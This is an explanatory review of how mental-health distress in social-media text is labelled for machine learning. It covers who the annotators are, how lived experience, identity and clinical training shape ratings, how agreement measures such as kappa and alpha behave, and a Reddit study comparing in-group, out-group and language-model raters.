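# Lived experience and the labelling of mental-health text: who rates distress, and what models learn from the ratings

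## How distress in text gets its label

Distress detection uses software to judge from a person's writing whether they are struggling and how badly. Researchers have built such systems for depression, suicide risk, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, mostly from Reddit and Twitter posts, and some technology companies scan their users' posts in a similar way. Most of the systems use supervised learning. Developers collect texts already labelled, for example, as "mild" or "severe", and adjust a program until its outputs match those labels. They then test it on labelled texts not used in training. Developers of software that judges chatbot replies to distressed people also need rated examples.

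An annotator, or rater, reads a text and assigns it a label. The single label that a dataset treats as correct for a text is its gold label, which may be a majority vote, an average or one expert's decision. In many datasets, the gold label began as a reading by someone who did not know the writer. Researchers have not settled how much that reading depends on the annotator's own life and profession, or what a program learns from it.

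Take an invented post on a general discussion forum:

> Third week of nights. I've stopped picking up when my sister rings, it's just easier. Fed the dog, did the bins, watched the same film twice. I'm fine, just tired.

Two annotators read the text carefully and rate the distress in it as none, mild, moderate or severe. Annotator A picks moderate, because the writer is cutting off a sister and explaining it away. Annotator B picks mild, reasoning that night shifts exhaust people and that someone who feeds the dog and takes the bins out is coping.

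Suppose a platform sends a crisis message, or alerts a moderator, whenever a post is labelled moderate or higher. If A has read the writer correctly but the platform uses B's label, it doesn't respond to someone who is pulling away from family. If B is right but the platform uses A's label, a tired shift worker gets an unwanted intervention. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a study of Reddit posts, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) warn that models can miss real crises or escalate in ways that alienate people. Some writers fear such escalation. For *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) closely read three mental-health training datasets. In one, built to grade suicide risk on Reddit, they found a writer who was considering going to hospital but was frightened of being unable to leave and of losing touch with friends who were all online.

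Developers have to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Gong, Dai and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, point to the F2-score, which counts missed cases more heavily, as a way to reflect the harm of overlooking a person at risk. Using this score makes the weighting explicit. An annotator who hesitates between mild and moderate may be making a similar trade-off without recording it.

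### Where labels come from

Sometimes the label comes from the writer's answers to a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, a common screening tool for depression. It asks how often the person has had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and the total indicates severity. Far more often, researchers search for keywords or for a disclosure, such as "I have been diagnosed with depression". Di Cara and colleagues (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, reviewed 119 Twitter datasets. Only 12 took their labels from a standard questionnaire or from people's own accounts of when they had been ill. Another 29 relied on disclosures and 51 on keywords, and for 14 the reviewers could not tell where the labels came from.

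Gong and colleagues point out that people's readiness to disclose a diagnosis depends on stigma, access to care and the norms of the platform, so the resulting errors are not random. A disclosure may also refer to a past illness, and it describes a person, whereas the software often has to judge a text. *Monitoring Depression Severity and Symptoms in User-Generated Content* (AlHamed, Bendayan and colleagues, 2024) drew on a collection of more than a million posts by people who reported a depression diagnosis, each marked "before" or "after" the diagnosis. Under that scheme, the post about night shifts would be labelled according to its date.

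The alternative is an observer who, like A and B, knows the writer only through the text. Observers also do much of the checking when labels start from keywords or disclosures. Di Cara and colleagues found human checkers in 54 of the 80 Twitter datasets of that kind. In 32 of those 54, the checkers had no reported background in mental health and were, for example, undergraduates or computer scientists.

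The wording of the scale affects an observer's rating. *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* describes Reddit posts that researchers in Maryland had annotated on four levels of risk. The "low" level reads in part, "I don't really think this person is at much risk of suicide". The level above it begins "I see indications", and the highest begins "I believe". Every level is worded as the annotator's own conviction, so two people who notice the same things in a post can still rate it differently if one is more convinced than the other.

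More recently, researchers have begun to use language models to judge texts. For *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese social-media dataset, researchers used the model Qwen3 to pick out posts with explicit evidence of a disorder, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital stay. Then 21 people with backgrounds in psychology, medicine, linguistics or related fields labelled symptoms and life events. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used language models to rate chatbot replies at scale, then checked the ratings against those of two clinically trained annotators on a sample of 60.

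### Who the observers are

Most observers are crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), students or clinicians. The Maryland researchers used both crowdworkers and medical experts. They gave the experts short instructions to follow their clinical training, and the crowdworkers long ones that listed risk factors to look for. Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024), in *PsyGUARD*, had three fourth-year psychology undergraduates label suicide risk in counselling text. AlHamed and colleagues recruited five clinical psychologists, each with at least three years' experience of diagnosing depression or anxiety. The groups are often this small or smaller. *Before the Labels* (2026) describes a dataset of clinical notes in which one trained annotator did the labelling and a physician independently reviewed 330 of the 12,759 notes, or 2.6%.

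What papers report about these people is mostly professional, where they report anything. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a suicide-risk benchmark, is unusually thorough: it gives the main psychiatrist's name, licence, employers and years of practice, and explains that the two colleagues who checked the labels had no hand in writing the severity scheme. At the other end, Andrasz (2023), in *Annotation Practices in Machine Learning Research On Depression*, a bachelor's thesis, looked at 64 papers with human annotators and found 14 that did not say who the annotators were. Of the rest, 32 used experts, 14 used non-experts and 4 used both. (One student did all the coding, so the counts are rough.)

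*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) audits what papers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text, report about their annotators. The details it checks for include recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay and age. A paper could report all of these six and readers would still not know whether any annotator had ever been depressed.

The same gap appears when researchers evaluate finished systems. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 mental-health papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Half of the papers relied only on automatic measures such as accuracy, and just over half had no human evaluation. Of the papers with human evaluation, 29% involved no mental-health experts. The review's paper-by-paper tables have a column for expert evaluators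 but none for evaluators who had experienced the condition themselves.

Those figures are about testing rather than who labelled the training data, but the two are connected. A researcher who tests a classifier only by its accuracy measures how often it matches the dataset's labels. Arnaout and colleagues list *PsyGUARD* among the papers with automatic measures and no human evaluation. A good score for that system therefore means agreement with labels that three students produced and that no separate group of readers questioned.

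### Experience, identity and profession

Discussions of annotators' backgrounds often conflate three things. *Lived experience* means having gone through the condition or hardship that a text describes. *Shared social identity* means belonging to the same group as the writer, such as veterans or mothers; annotators who share the writer's identity are in-group, and the others are out-group. *Professional background* means training or work in a relevant field. For a post by a depressed veteran, a psychiatrist who served in the army and later had depression has all three, while a veteran who has never had depression and has no clinical training has only the shared identity.

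A study's recruitment rules determine which of these its results apply to. Aquilina and colleagues define in-group raters by demographics, so a mother who rates posts from a forum for mothers counts as in-group whether or not she has felt what the posts describe. Studies that recruit clinicians select for profession and usually don't mention the clinicians' own histories. Mathur and colleagues saw no evidence of patient participation in the research community they studied and describe lived experience as a critical absence from its datasets. They also say the work was intensely personal for many of the researchers. Some of those researchers may well have had relevant histories that no dataset records.

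Screening questions can miss people who have direct experience of a topic. In *Activating the Annotator*, a study of hate speech, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. They used screening questions to select 52 people with direct experience of the topic and 52 without it. They then asked each person to describe their connection to the topic: direct personal experience, close community membership, professional or academic work, or an observer's interest. Seven of the 52 people selected for lacking direct experience said they had it, mostly because the screening questions had covered a narrower range of experience. A mental-health study that screens for a formal diagnosis of depression could similarly miss people with relevant experience, since many people go through depression without being diagnosed.

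### What agreement figures measure

Researchers usually defend a set of labels by showing that annotators agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It overstates how consistent the annotators are when one label is very common. If two people each flagged five of the same 100 posts at random, they would still agree on about 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It expresses how far two annotators exceed chance agreement, as a fraction of the most by which they could exceed it:

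κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own overall rate of flagging but assigned the flags at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed between annotators to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and its ordinal form gives more weight to a disagreement between none and severe than to one between mild and moderate. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings. It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random error. Some versions count it as disagreement when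 one rater always scores two points higher than another, and others do not, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

These figures are hard to compare across tasks. AlHamed and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for clinical psychologists who judged depression in tweets, and Arnaout and colleagues report the same value for two researchers who recorded what papers contained. The two tasks may still differ in difficulty, because kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on the judgements. Agreement also depends on the choice of texts. In the hate-speech study, annotators who labelled in the ordinary way reached an alpha of only 0.11, and Munir and colleagues attribute this to their own choice of posts on which people with different experience would plausibly differ.

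Even on a single set of texts, quite different patterns of disagreement can produce a middling kappa. Suppose raters A and B read the same 100 posts and flag the serious ones. A flags 40 and B flags 20, all of them among A's 40. They agree on 80 posts: the 20 that both flag and the 60 that neither does. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.2 for "serious" plus 0.6 × 0.8 for "not serious", or 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55.

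Yet A and B may rank all 100 posts in the same order, from least to most worrying. A starts calling posts serious earlier in that order than B does. This is a *threshold difference*, and the post about night shifts could be one of the 20 that fall between their two thresholds.

Now take annotators C and D, who flag 30 posts each and have 20 in common.

| Pair | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
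|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80% | 56% | 0.55 |
| C and D | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |

The figures are nearly the same, but moving one person's cut-off would not make C and D agree, because each flagged ten posts that the other did not. If the pattern is stable, they have a *cue difference*, meaning that they rank the posts differently because they treat different things as signs of distress. For example, C might respond to a mention of unanswered calls from a sister, and D to a mention of three weeks of broken sleep.

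Thresholds differ even when no annotator is involved. Di Cara and colleagues found that some studies counted people as depressed above a score of 22 on the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire, and others only above 30. Someone who scores 26 would be labelled depressed in some datasets but not in others. A coarse scale makes the problem worse. In a pilot by AlHamed and colleagues, psychologists struggled with cases between mild and moderate, so the team replaced its four levels with a scale from 0 to 9. They accepted that agreement might fall, since ten levels give annotators more ways to differ.

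Yes-or-no flags can suggest how two annotators differ, but they cannot settle it. B's flagged posts would all be among A's even if the two ranked those 20 shared posts in opposite orders, and some of the mismatches between C and D could be lapses of attention. Graded ratings, repeat ratings by the same people and written reasons help distinguish these cases. Most datasets instead keep a single gold label, which depends heavily on who is on the panel. A majority vote among A, B and a third annotator would mark 40 of the 100 posts as serious if the third had A's threshold, but only 20 if the third had B's. Perspectivists, who hold that differing labels on a subjective task can be legitimate readings, would keep the annotators' labels separate.

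## Three views of what disagreement means

Whether a dataset should keep A's and B's labels apart depends on why the two disagree about the post on night shifts. One of them may have misread it. Both may have read it reasonably, but from different positions in life. Or the difference may be individual, and may even depend on what each had in mind that afternoon. Researchers who favour different explanations collect labels differently, and they can disagree about whether a given kappa is good or bad. Several researchers combine these explanations.

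### One clinical standard

On this view, someone who posts about their life is in a certain degree of distress or danger, regardless of how readers interpret the post. Judging that degree is a skill that clinicians train for years to acquire. When annotators disagree, usually someone has made a mistake or the instructions were vague. The remedy is to write a better rubric, train the annotators and have experts settle the remaining disputes.

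There is also a practical case for a single standard. A platform has to apply one policy to everybody's posts. If two moderators treat the same post differently, the response a writer gets depends on who was on shift. Outsiders can also read a written policy and object to it.

*Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (Park, Baik and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build a benchmark of harmful suicide content in Korean. Annotators judged the danger a post poses to its readers, not the risk to its writer. They labelled each post as illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless or unrelated to suicide. Park and colleagues argue that the task requires clinical expertise because the posts contain drug names, slang and abbreviations, and because someone has to decide on an appropriate response.

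The team collected 43,244 posts and used language models to select a small set for labelling, partly to spare the annotators distress. A medical doctor and a psychiatry professor then each labelled every post alone, in batches of 196, 175 and 95, and wrote down their reasons. After each batch, they met the researchers to revise the labelling guide. At the first meeting they refined seven subcategories, added two and removed one, and at the second they merged four into two. After the second phase, Cohen's kappa for the category labels was 0.77. Where the two still disagreed on a category, another psychiatry professor joined them, the three reached a consensus, and they combined the two written rationales into one.

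The finished guide also helped GPT-3.5 separate illegal or harmful posts from the rest. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the model scored 38 out of 100 when given only the category names and 59 when given full descriptions of the categories and subcategories. This suggests that experts can put a good part of their judgement into writing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a single standard.

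The kappa is less conclusive because it shows only that two experts who had revised a guide together applied it in much the same way. Another team might have set different boundaries between the labels. The researchers also dropped 14 posts about subcultures such as games and comics because none of the annotators could understand them, though people from those subcultures might have.

Discussion among experts does not always bring high agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), two psychology professors and two doctoral students, all specialists in the subject, judged whether news and Reddit texts expressed stigma about mental illness. They used a codebook, refined its rules over four rounds and discussed every disagreement. Exact agreement on whether stigma was present was 66%, and chance-corrected agreement was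 0.40. When everyone saw stigma, they mostly agreed on the kind, although there were few such texts. The team had deliberately added difficult texts in later rounds, which probably lowered the overall figure. A defender of the single standard could reply that the rules still needed work, especially for distinguishing texts that display stigma from texts that only discuss it.

### Several legitimate standards

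Perspectivists do not assume that an annotator who disagrees with the rest is wrong. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. An annotator whose ratings fall far from the average is statistically biased, but if that person belongs to the affected community and knows more about the context, the average may be the prejudiced reading. They count lived experience as a form of expertise, and they object to averaging because people differ in how well they understand a text and in how much a system's actions affect them.

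Suppose B has worked nights for years and nobody else on the panel has. The others all choose "moderate", so a majority vote discards B's "mild", even though only B knows what a third week of nights feels like. A higher rating could be outvoted in the same way, for example if A once hid a depression behind the words "just tired" and the rest of the panel had no such experience.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers gather several opinions and then reduce them to one label by vote or discussion. In the strong form, they keep all the labels when they train and test a model. Under this definition, the consensus meetings about Korean suicide content count as weak perspectivism. The sharper dispute is therefore over whether to keep the disagreements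 in the training data.

Basile and colleagues extend their argument to medicine, where people often expect objective answers. They cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. They also admit that perspectivism requires more raters, does not suit standard machine-learning methods, and leaves developers without a single set of correct answers to test against. Separating real differences of view from carelessness remains an open problem. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including some texts with an obvious answer, and checking whether annotators give the same label when they see a text twice.

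Aquilina and colleagues apply this position to posts about distress. They call such judgements "pluralistic" and say perspectivist annotation is "virtually absent" from datasets of mental-health distress. They draw on psychological research in which people recognised emotions more accurately in members of their own group. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) provides some support for this for emotions in general. Annotators demographically similar to the writers caught more of the emotions the writers had reported, but their labels were no more precise.

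In the related case of mental-health research, patients have long demanded a say. Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen (2024), in *Persons or Data Points?*, give two kinds of reason for including them. One concerns knowledge, since according to standpoint theory, marginalised people who reflect critically on their position can notice things that others miss, such as a mistaken assumption behind a study. The other is ethical. People affected by research have a right to help shape it, whether or not the results improve, a demand expressed in the motto "Nothing about us without us".

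Skorburg and colleagues argue for involving patients even if a system built without them might predict better. They say that leaving patients out treats people as instruments and gives up the benefits of involving them. They add that people whom researchers have asked about emotion detection on social media mostly disliked it. They also question what such systems predict, often a score on a symptom scale that may leave out things that matter more to patients, such as side effects, housing or friends.

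This argument calls for more than a different set of annotators. Skorburg and colleagues want patients to help choose the questions and methods, and to take part in oversight. If a research team has already defined the four levels, an annotator with depression has no say in what "severe" means. Standpoint theory also requires critical reflection, so it does not imply that everyone who has been depressed reads other people's posts better.

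Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, chose two annotators without medical training to represent the patient's side, because patients receive the doctor's reply. They cited earlier findings that clinicians often overlook openings for empathy and that patients and clinicians rate the same clinician's empathy differently. The texts were 1,296 general health questions that patients had sent to doctors online, rather than posts about distress. The annotators decided whether each question called for an emotional reaction, such as warmth or concern, and whether it called for the doctor to show understanding of the patient's feelings or situation.

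Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.52 for emotional reactions and 0.40 for understanding. For example, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty in a question about pain and the menstrual cycle, while the male annotator saw a factual request.

Because they were laypeople, the annotators failed to recognise some serious symptoms. The language model GPT-4o marked 100 questions as needing an emotional reaction because of serious symptoms, when the annotators had not. The researchers reviewed 25 of these and concluded that GPT-4o was right about 10, including one about complications after a liver transplant. They judged that it was wrong about 11, where the symptoms were vivid but minor, and that the other 4 were borderline.

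The study is also a weaker test of lived experience than it first appears. The two annotators were graduates in computer science and linguistics, and the researchers did not select them for having had any of the conditions in the questions. Although the researchers replaced the clinician's standard with a patient's, they still worked towards a single standard. They trained the annotators on 200 questions and held meetings to align their labels. When they later trained classifiers on the human labels, they used only the questions on which both annotators had agreed.

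### Individuals and circumstances

B's years of night work may well affect how B reads the post, but many night workers might agree with A. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) warns against the ecological fallacy, which is the assumption that individuals behave like the average of their group.

Suppose 70% of clinicians and 55% of other people would rate the post moderate. A large enough study would find this gap, but the best guess for any one person's label is "moderate" whether or not that person is a clinician.

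The evidence for this view comes mainly from research on topics other than mental health. Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of individual toxicity ratings. They suggest that attitudes, moral values and psychological traits may matter too. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues report that models learned more from knowing which annotator gave a label than from that person's demographics. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise attributes much of the variation in labels to how individuals differ on certain texts. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that group identity matters more for socially charged subjects than for tasks such as judging whether words are similar.

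These results weaken the case for using demographics as a stand-in for a point of view. They provide much less evidence about clinical training or a history of depression, which are more directly relevant to how someone reads a post about distress.

The same person may also read a text differently on different occasions. Munir and colleagues argue that someone can label texts without a relevant experience coming to mind. In their hate-speech experiment, asking people to recall their experience raised their ratings of harm, but recruiting people with direct experience did not by itself raise them. If distress works in the same way, it matters whether annotators were thinking about a past depression when they rated a post, and a recruitment form that records the depression does not capture this.

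Researchers who take this view need to record which annotator gave each label, have annotators rate some posts twice, and ask them what influenced their ratings. They should also be wary of treating the labels of one annotator with depression as the view of people with depression in general.

### Applying a rule or reporting a reading

Some of the dispute comes from giving annotators different tasks under the same name. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two such tasks in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators apply someone else's rule, even if they would have judged the text differently. In *descriptive* annotation, they report their own reading.

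Under a prescriptive design, disagreement shows that an annotator misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, so the researchers have something to fix. Under a descriptive design, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to measure, but it may also be carelessness. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers choose one design and state which. Otherwise, the labels neither follow a consistent rule nor show clearly what different people think.

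They demonstrated the difference with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts, some of them hateful. Each group of 20 received different instructions:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

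Detailed guidelines made a large difference to agreement, but a short definition made none. Without a detailed rule, people seem to have relied on their own judgement, even when the question was about criteria. So a high kappa can result from annotators closely following a guide that may be wrong, and a low kappa can come from annotators who would readily agree if given a rule.

A researcher could ask a prescriptive question about the night-shift post, such as whether it meets the guide's criteria for moderate distress, or a descriptive one, such as how distressed the writer seems to the annotator. A and B could agree on the first question and disagree on the second without either being inconsistent. Neither answer would show how distressed the writer actually was.

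Mental-health datasets sometimes mix prescriptive and descriptive tasks. The Maryland researchers' list of risk factors suits a prescriptive design, but their risk levels, worded as the annotator's own belief, suit a descriptive one. Annotators may also think about what will happen to the writer. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibits. An annotator who knows that "moderate" triggers a crisis message might similarly hesitate to choose that label.

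Clearer task instructions would resolve some disagreements, but Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes them can overlook minority views if marginalised people have no part in the writing. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where everyone counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, and say that the right place on it depends on the task. They consider it unreasonable to use untrained annotators when a task requires medical knowledge.

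Distress is hard to place on that range. A rater may need clinical training to recognise a dangerous combination of symptoms, and familiarity with how new mothers talk to tell whether a new mother's joke about running away is alarming or ordinary.

### Where the views part

The three views imply different answers to four testable questions. Their proponents rarely state these answers, so the table lists what follows from each view. The last row covers the cross-perspective test, in which researchers train a model on one group's labels and score it against another group's labels on unseen texts.

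| Question | One clinical standard | Several legitimate standards | Individuals and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does lived experience change the label? | Somewhat, but clear rules and training remove most of the effect | Yes, and people with similar experience differ from others in a consistent way | Sometimes, depending on the person, the text and what they have in mind |
| Does clinical training bring agreement? | Yes, because clinicians learn to recognise the same signs | It may, but the agreement reflects clinical norms and other groups can reasonably differ | Only in part, because clinicians keep their own habits and thresholds |
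| Can evidence from outside the labels show who is right? | Yes, and it favours trained raters | Only for some judgements, and it may favour people who share the writer's experience | Yes, but it favours particular annotators more than whole groups |
| What does a model learn from one group's labels? | Mostly general signs of distress, so it also does well on another group's labels | Partly that group's way of reading, so it does worse on another group's labels | The habits of the people who labelled its data, so it may struggle even with new annotators from the same group |

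Some results would fit more than one view. If clinicians agree with one another more than laypeople do, they may be judging the writer's condition more accurately, or they may have learned the same conventions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need evidence about the writer, such as a questionnaire the writer filled in at the time of the post.

Whether to keep the groups' labels separate depends partly on how the groups differ. If clinicians and people who have been depressed differ only in their thresholds, a developer could train one model and choose its cut-off by weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false alarms. If the groups respond to different cues, no cut-off would satisfy both, and the case for separate labels is much stronger. That case also requires people within each group to be reasonably alike. If clinicians differ from one another as much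 as they differ from people with lived experience, sorting the labels by group would preserve little of the disagreement.

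## Whether lived experience changes the label

In a direct test, people who have been depressed and people who have not would rate the severity of the same posts, and a researcher would compare their labels. The closest studies each differ from this design. In one, people rated real posts about distress, but the researchers grouped the raters by identity, such as being a veteran or a mother, rather than by illness. Another recruited raters for their direct experience of hate speech rather than distress. A few compared people with and without depression, but they used short invented descriptions instead of posts.

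### Six communities on Reddit

Aquilina and colleagues took posts from six Reddit forums, one each for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. None of the forums is mainly about mental health. From each one they drew 40 posts at random and another 160 that keyword searches and a language model had flagged as showing distress. They recruited 321 US adults online, most of whom labelled about 30 posts. Every post they kept had at least four labels each from in-group and out-group raters. After quality checks, they had 9,587 judgements on 1,198 posts.

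Raters chose between "none", "mild" and "moderate+", and if they saw any distress, they also said whether the writer was seeking support. Under their codebook, "mild" required the writer to mention a negative feeling outright, while "moderate+" required something more, such as disrupted sleep or work, hopelessness, or any thought of self-harm. The invented post about night shifts is hard to label under these rules because the writer admits only to being tired but has stopped answering a sister's calls.

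Raters also had to pass a practice test, which excluded anyone who disagreed with the researchers' labels on more than three of ten posts. The researchers had chosen practice posts that they found clear, so the test probably removed mostly careless raters. It may also have removed a few whose experience led them to read posts differently, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

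In-group and out-group raters saw at least mild distress at almost the same rate, in 77.2% and 77.1% of their judgements respectively. But when the researchers pooled each group's labels into one severity label per post, the two labels differed on 441 posts, or 37%. The out-group's label was lower on 231 of these and higher on 210. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two panels of four from the same group would also disagree on some posts.

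### How large the in-group effect is

To separate the effect of group membership from the quirks of particular posts and raters, the researchers used a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds that rater i sees distress in post j = β₀ + β(forum) + γ(forum) × IG + u(j) + v(i)

If a rater has an 80% chance of seeing distress in a post, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4. On this scale, separate influences can be added together, and their total always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

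β₀ sets a starting level, and β(forum) adjusts it because posts in some forums express distress more often than in others. IG equals 1 if the rater shares the identity that the forum is for, and 0 otherwise, so γ(forum) is the difference that being in-group makes in that forum. The term u(j) captures how distressed post j looks to everyone who reads it. The term v(i) captures how readily rater i sees distress in any post, which amounts to a personal threshold. Without it, 30 labels from one unusually cautious veteran would count as 30 independent pieces of evidence about veterans.

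A second version of the model predicts whether a rater's judgement (distress or no distress) matches the in-group's pooled label for that post, using a single γ for all six forums. The researchers pooled the labels with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's typical errors and gives less weight to inconsistent raters. When testing an in-group rater, they left that rater's own label out of the pool.

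The estimate of γ was 0.17, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.39). In-group raters therefore had about 18% higher odds than out-group raters of matching the in-group's label. In practice this is a small effect. In-group raters matched the label 82.3% of the time and out-group raters 80.5%, a difference of about half a post in a batch of 30. On whether the writer was seeking support, in-group and out-group raters matched the in-group's label almost equally often (77.5% and 77.1%).

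In five of the six communities, in-group raters agreed with one another about severity slightly less than out-group raters did. The exception was the non-binary forum, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 among in-group raters and 0.32 among out-group raters.

Even the small effect on matching may not come from identity. In-group raters knew which forum the posts came from, and those who did not already use it spent five to ten minutes browsing it, while out-group raters saw only the text. Two raters with identical backgrounds might rate the post about a "third week of nights" differently if only one knew that it appeared on a forum for new fathers. That rater might picture someone who is up every night with a baby.

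Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their result as an effect of reading conditions. They would have needed both informed and uninformed raters in each group to isolate the effect of identity. They could check only whether long familiarity with a forum mattered, and it didn't seem to. The 57 in-group raters who already used their forum matched the in-group label 82.6% of the time, and the 106 newcomers matched it 82.1% of the time.

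### Differences between communities

Most of the posts in the study had obvious signs of distress, because the researchers had searched for them. People may not need inside knowledge to recognise distress in such posts. The 240 posts drawn at random are closer to what a moderator would see, and in-group raters found no distress in about half of them. On these posts, the in-group effect varied significantly from forum to forum. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that in-group raters were more likely than out-group raters to see distress, or to match the in-group's pooled label.

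| Forum for | Seeing distress: odds ratio (95% interval) | Matching the in-group label: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.02 (0.33–3.16) | 0.70 (0.33–1.49) |
| Women | 0.83 (0.27–2.55) | 0.66 (0.34–1.30) |
| Non-binary people | 0.37 (0.14–1.01) | 2.96 (1.66–5.29) |
| Veterans | 1.02 (0.35–3.02) | 0.61 (0.31–1.22) |
| Mothers | 2.67 (0.90–7.92) | 1.74 (0.97–3.11) |
| Fathers | 7.34 (2.43–22.23) | 1.93 (1.09–3.42) |

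Testing six communities raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. Two results remained significant. Fathers were much more likely than outsiders to see distress in fathers' posts, and non-binary raters were more likely than outsiders to match their own group's label. Both estimates have wide intervals, so the true sizes of the effects are very uncertain.

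The direction of the difference also varies, with fathers seeing more distress than outsiders did and non-binary raters, if anything, seeing less. It is unclear which communities have an in-group advantage in matching the label. In the full set of posts, mothers and fathers had the largest advantages, but neither was statistically significant after correction. Aquilina and colleagues therefore base their argument on the overall effect and its variation across communities, and make no claim about any one of them.

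Veterans differed from out-group raters mainly over support-seeking. Among the random posts from the veterans' forum in which raters saw distress, out-group raters thought the writer was seeking support 86.3% of the time, and veterans 62.7%. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The researchers connect it with military norms of self-reliance. The labels are consistent with two explanations. Veterans may know that a comrade who describes a hard week is often not asking for anything, or their own reluctance to ask for help may lead them to miss a request.

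To understand the disagreements, the researchers closely read 60 posts on which the groups' labels diverged strongly. In some cases, the in-group rated distress higher. In one post, a pregnant woman joked that her baby would burst out of her like the creature in the film *Alien*. Mothers rated the post moderate+, while outsiders saw no distress. One participating veteran wrote that veterans habitually hide their feelings, so raters have to infer them.

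In other cases, in-group raters chose lower labels than outsiders did. When a veteran described fireworks bringing on a feeling of losing touch with reality, outsiders chose "moderate+" and veterans chose "mild", perhaps because they see it as something many of them go through every July. Veterans also gave more weight to the writer's present condition. When a writer described a past suicide attempt followed by stable treatment and a return to work, veterans chose "none" and outsiders chose "moderate+".

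These look like cue differences, since veterans rated some posts higher than outsiders did and others lower. However, the researchers chose posts on which the groups disagreed, so the examples cannot show how common each pattern is. Raters did not explain individual labels, so the reasons are the researchers' interpretation, informed by participants' comments after the task.

### How language models rated the same posts

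Aquilina and colleagues also gave the posts and the codebook to language models and compared their answers with the in-group's pooled labels. They did not train the models on these labels. They tested three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three leading commercial models from 2025. The table gives the share of posts that each model rated higher or lower than the in-group. For the open-weight families, it uses the versions trained to reason before answering.

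| Rater | Too high, all posts | Too low, all posts | Too high, random posts | Too low, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group people, pooled | 18% | 19% | – | – |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 43% | 4% | 38% | 5% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 33% | 7% | 25% | 11% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 23% | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19% | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% | 6% | 30% |

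The open-weight models tended to overestimate distress. On posts that the in-group had rated none or mild, they were right less than half the time, and most of their errors were overestimates. On posts rated moderate+, they were right about 85% of the time. The out-group's errors were roughly balanced between too high and too low, which suggests the models were not simply rating posts as outsiders would.

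The commercial models err in different ways. GPT-5 rated about half of the posts that the in-group had rated none as showing distress, and it underrated many of the moderate+ ones. It looks balanced overall only because these errors cancel out. More reasoning time did not help. Claude Opus 4 erred towards lower ratings and would miss more serious posts. A platform that switched from one of these models to another could therefore change how often it intervenes without changing its policy. Newer models may err differently.

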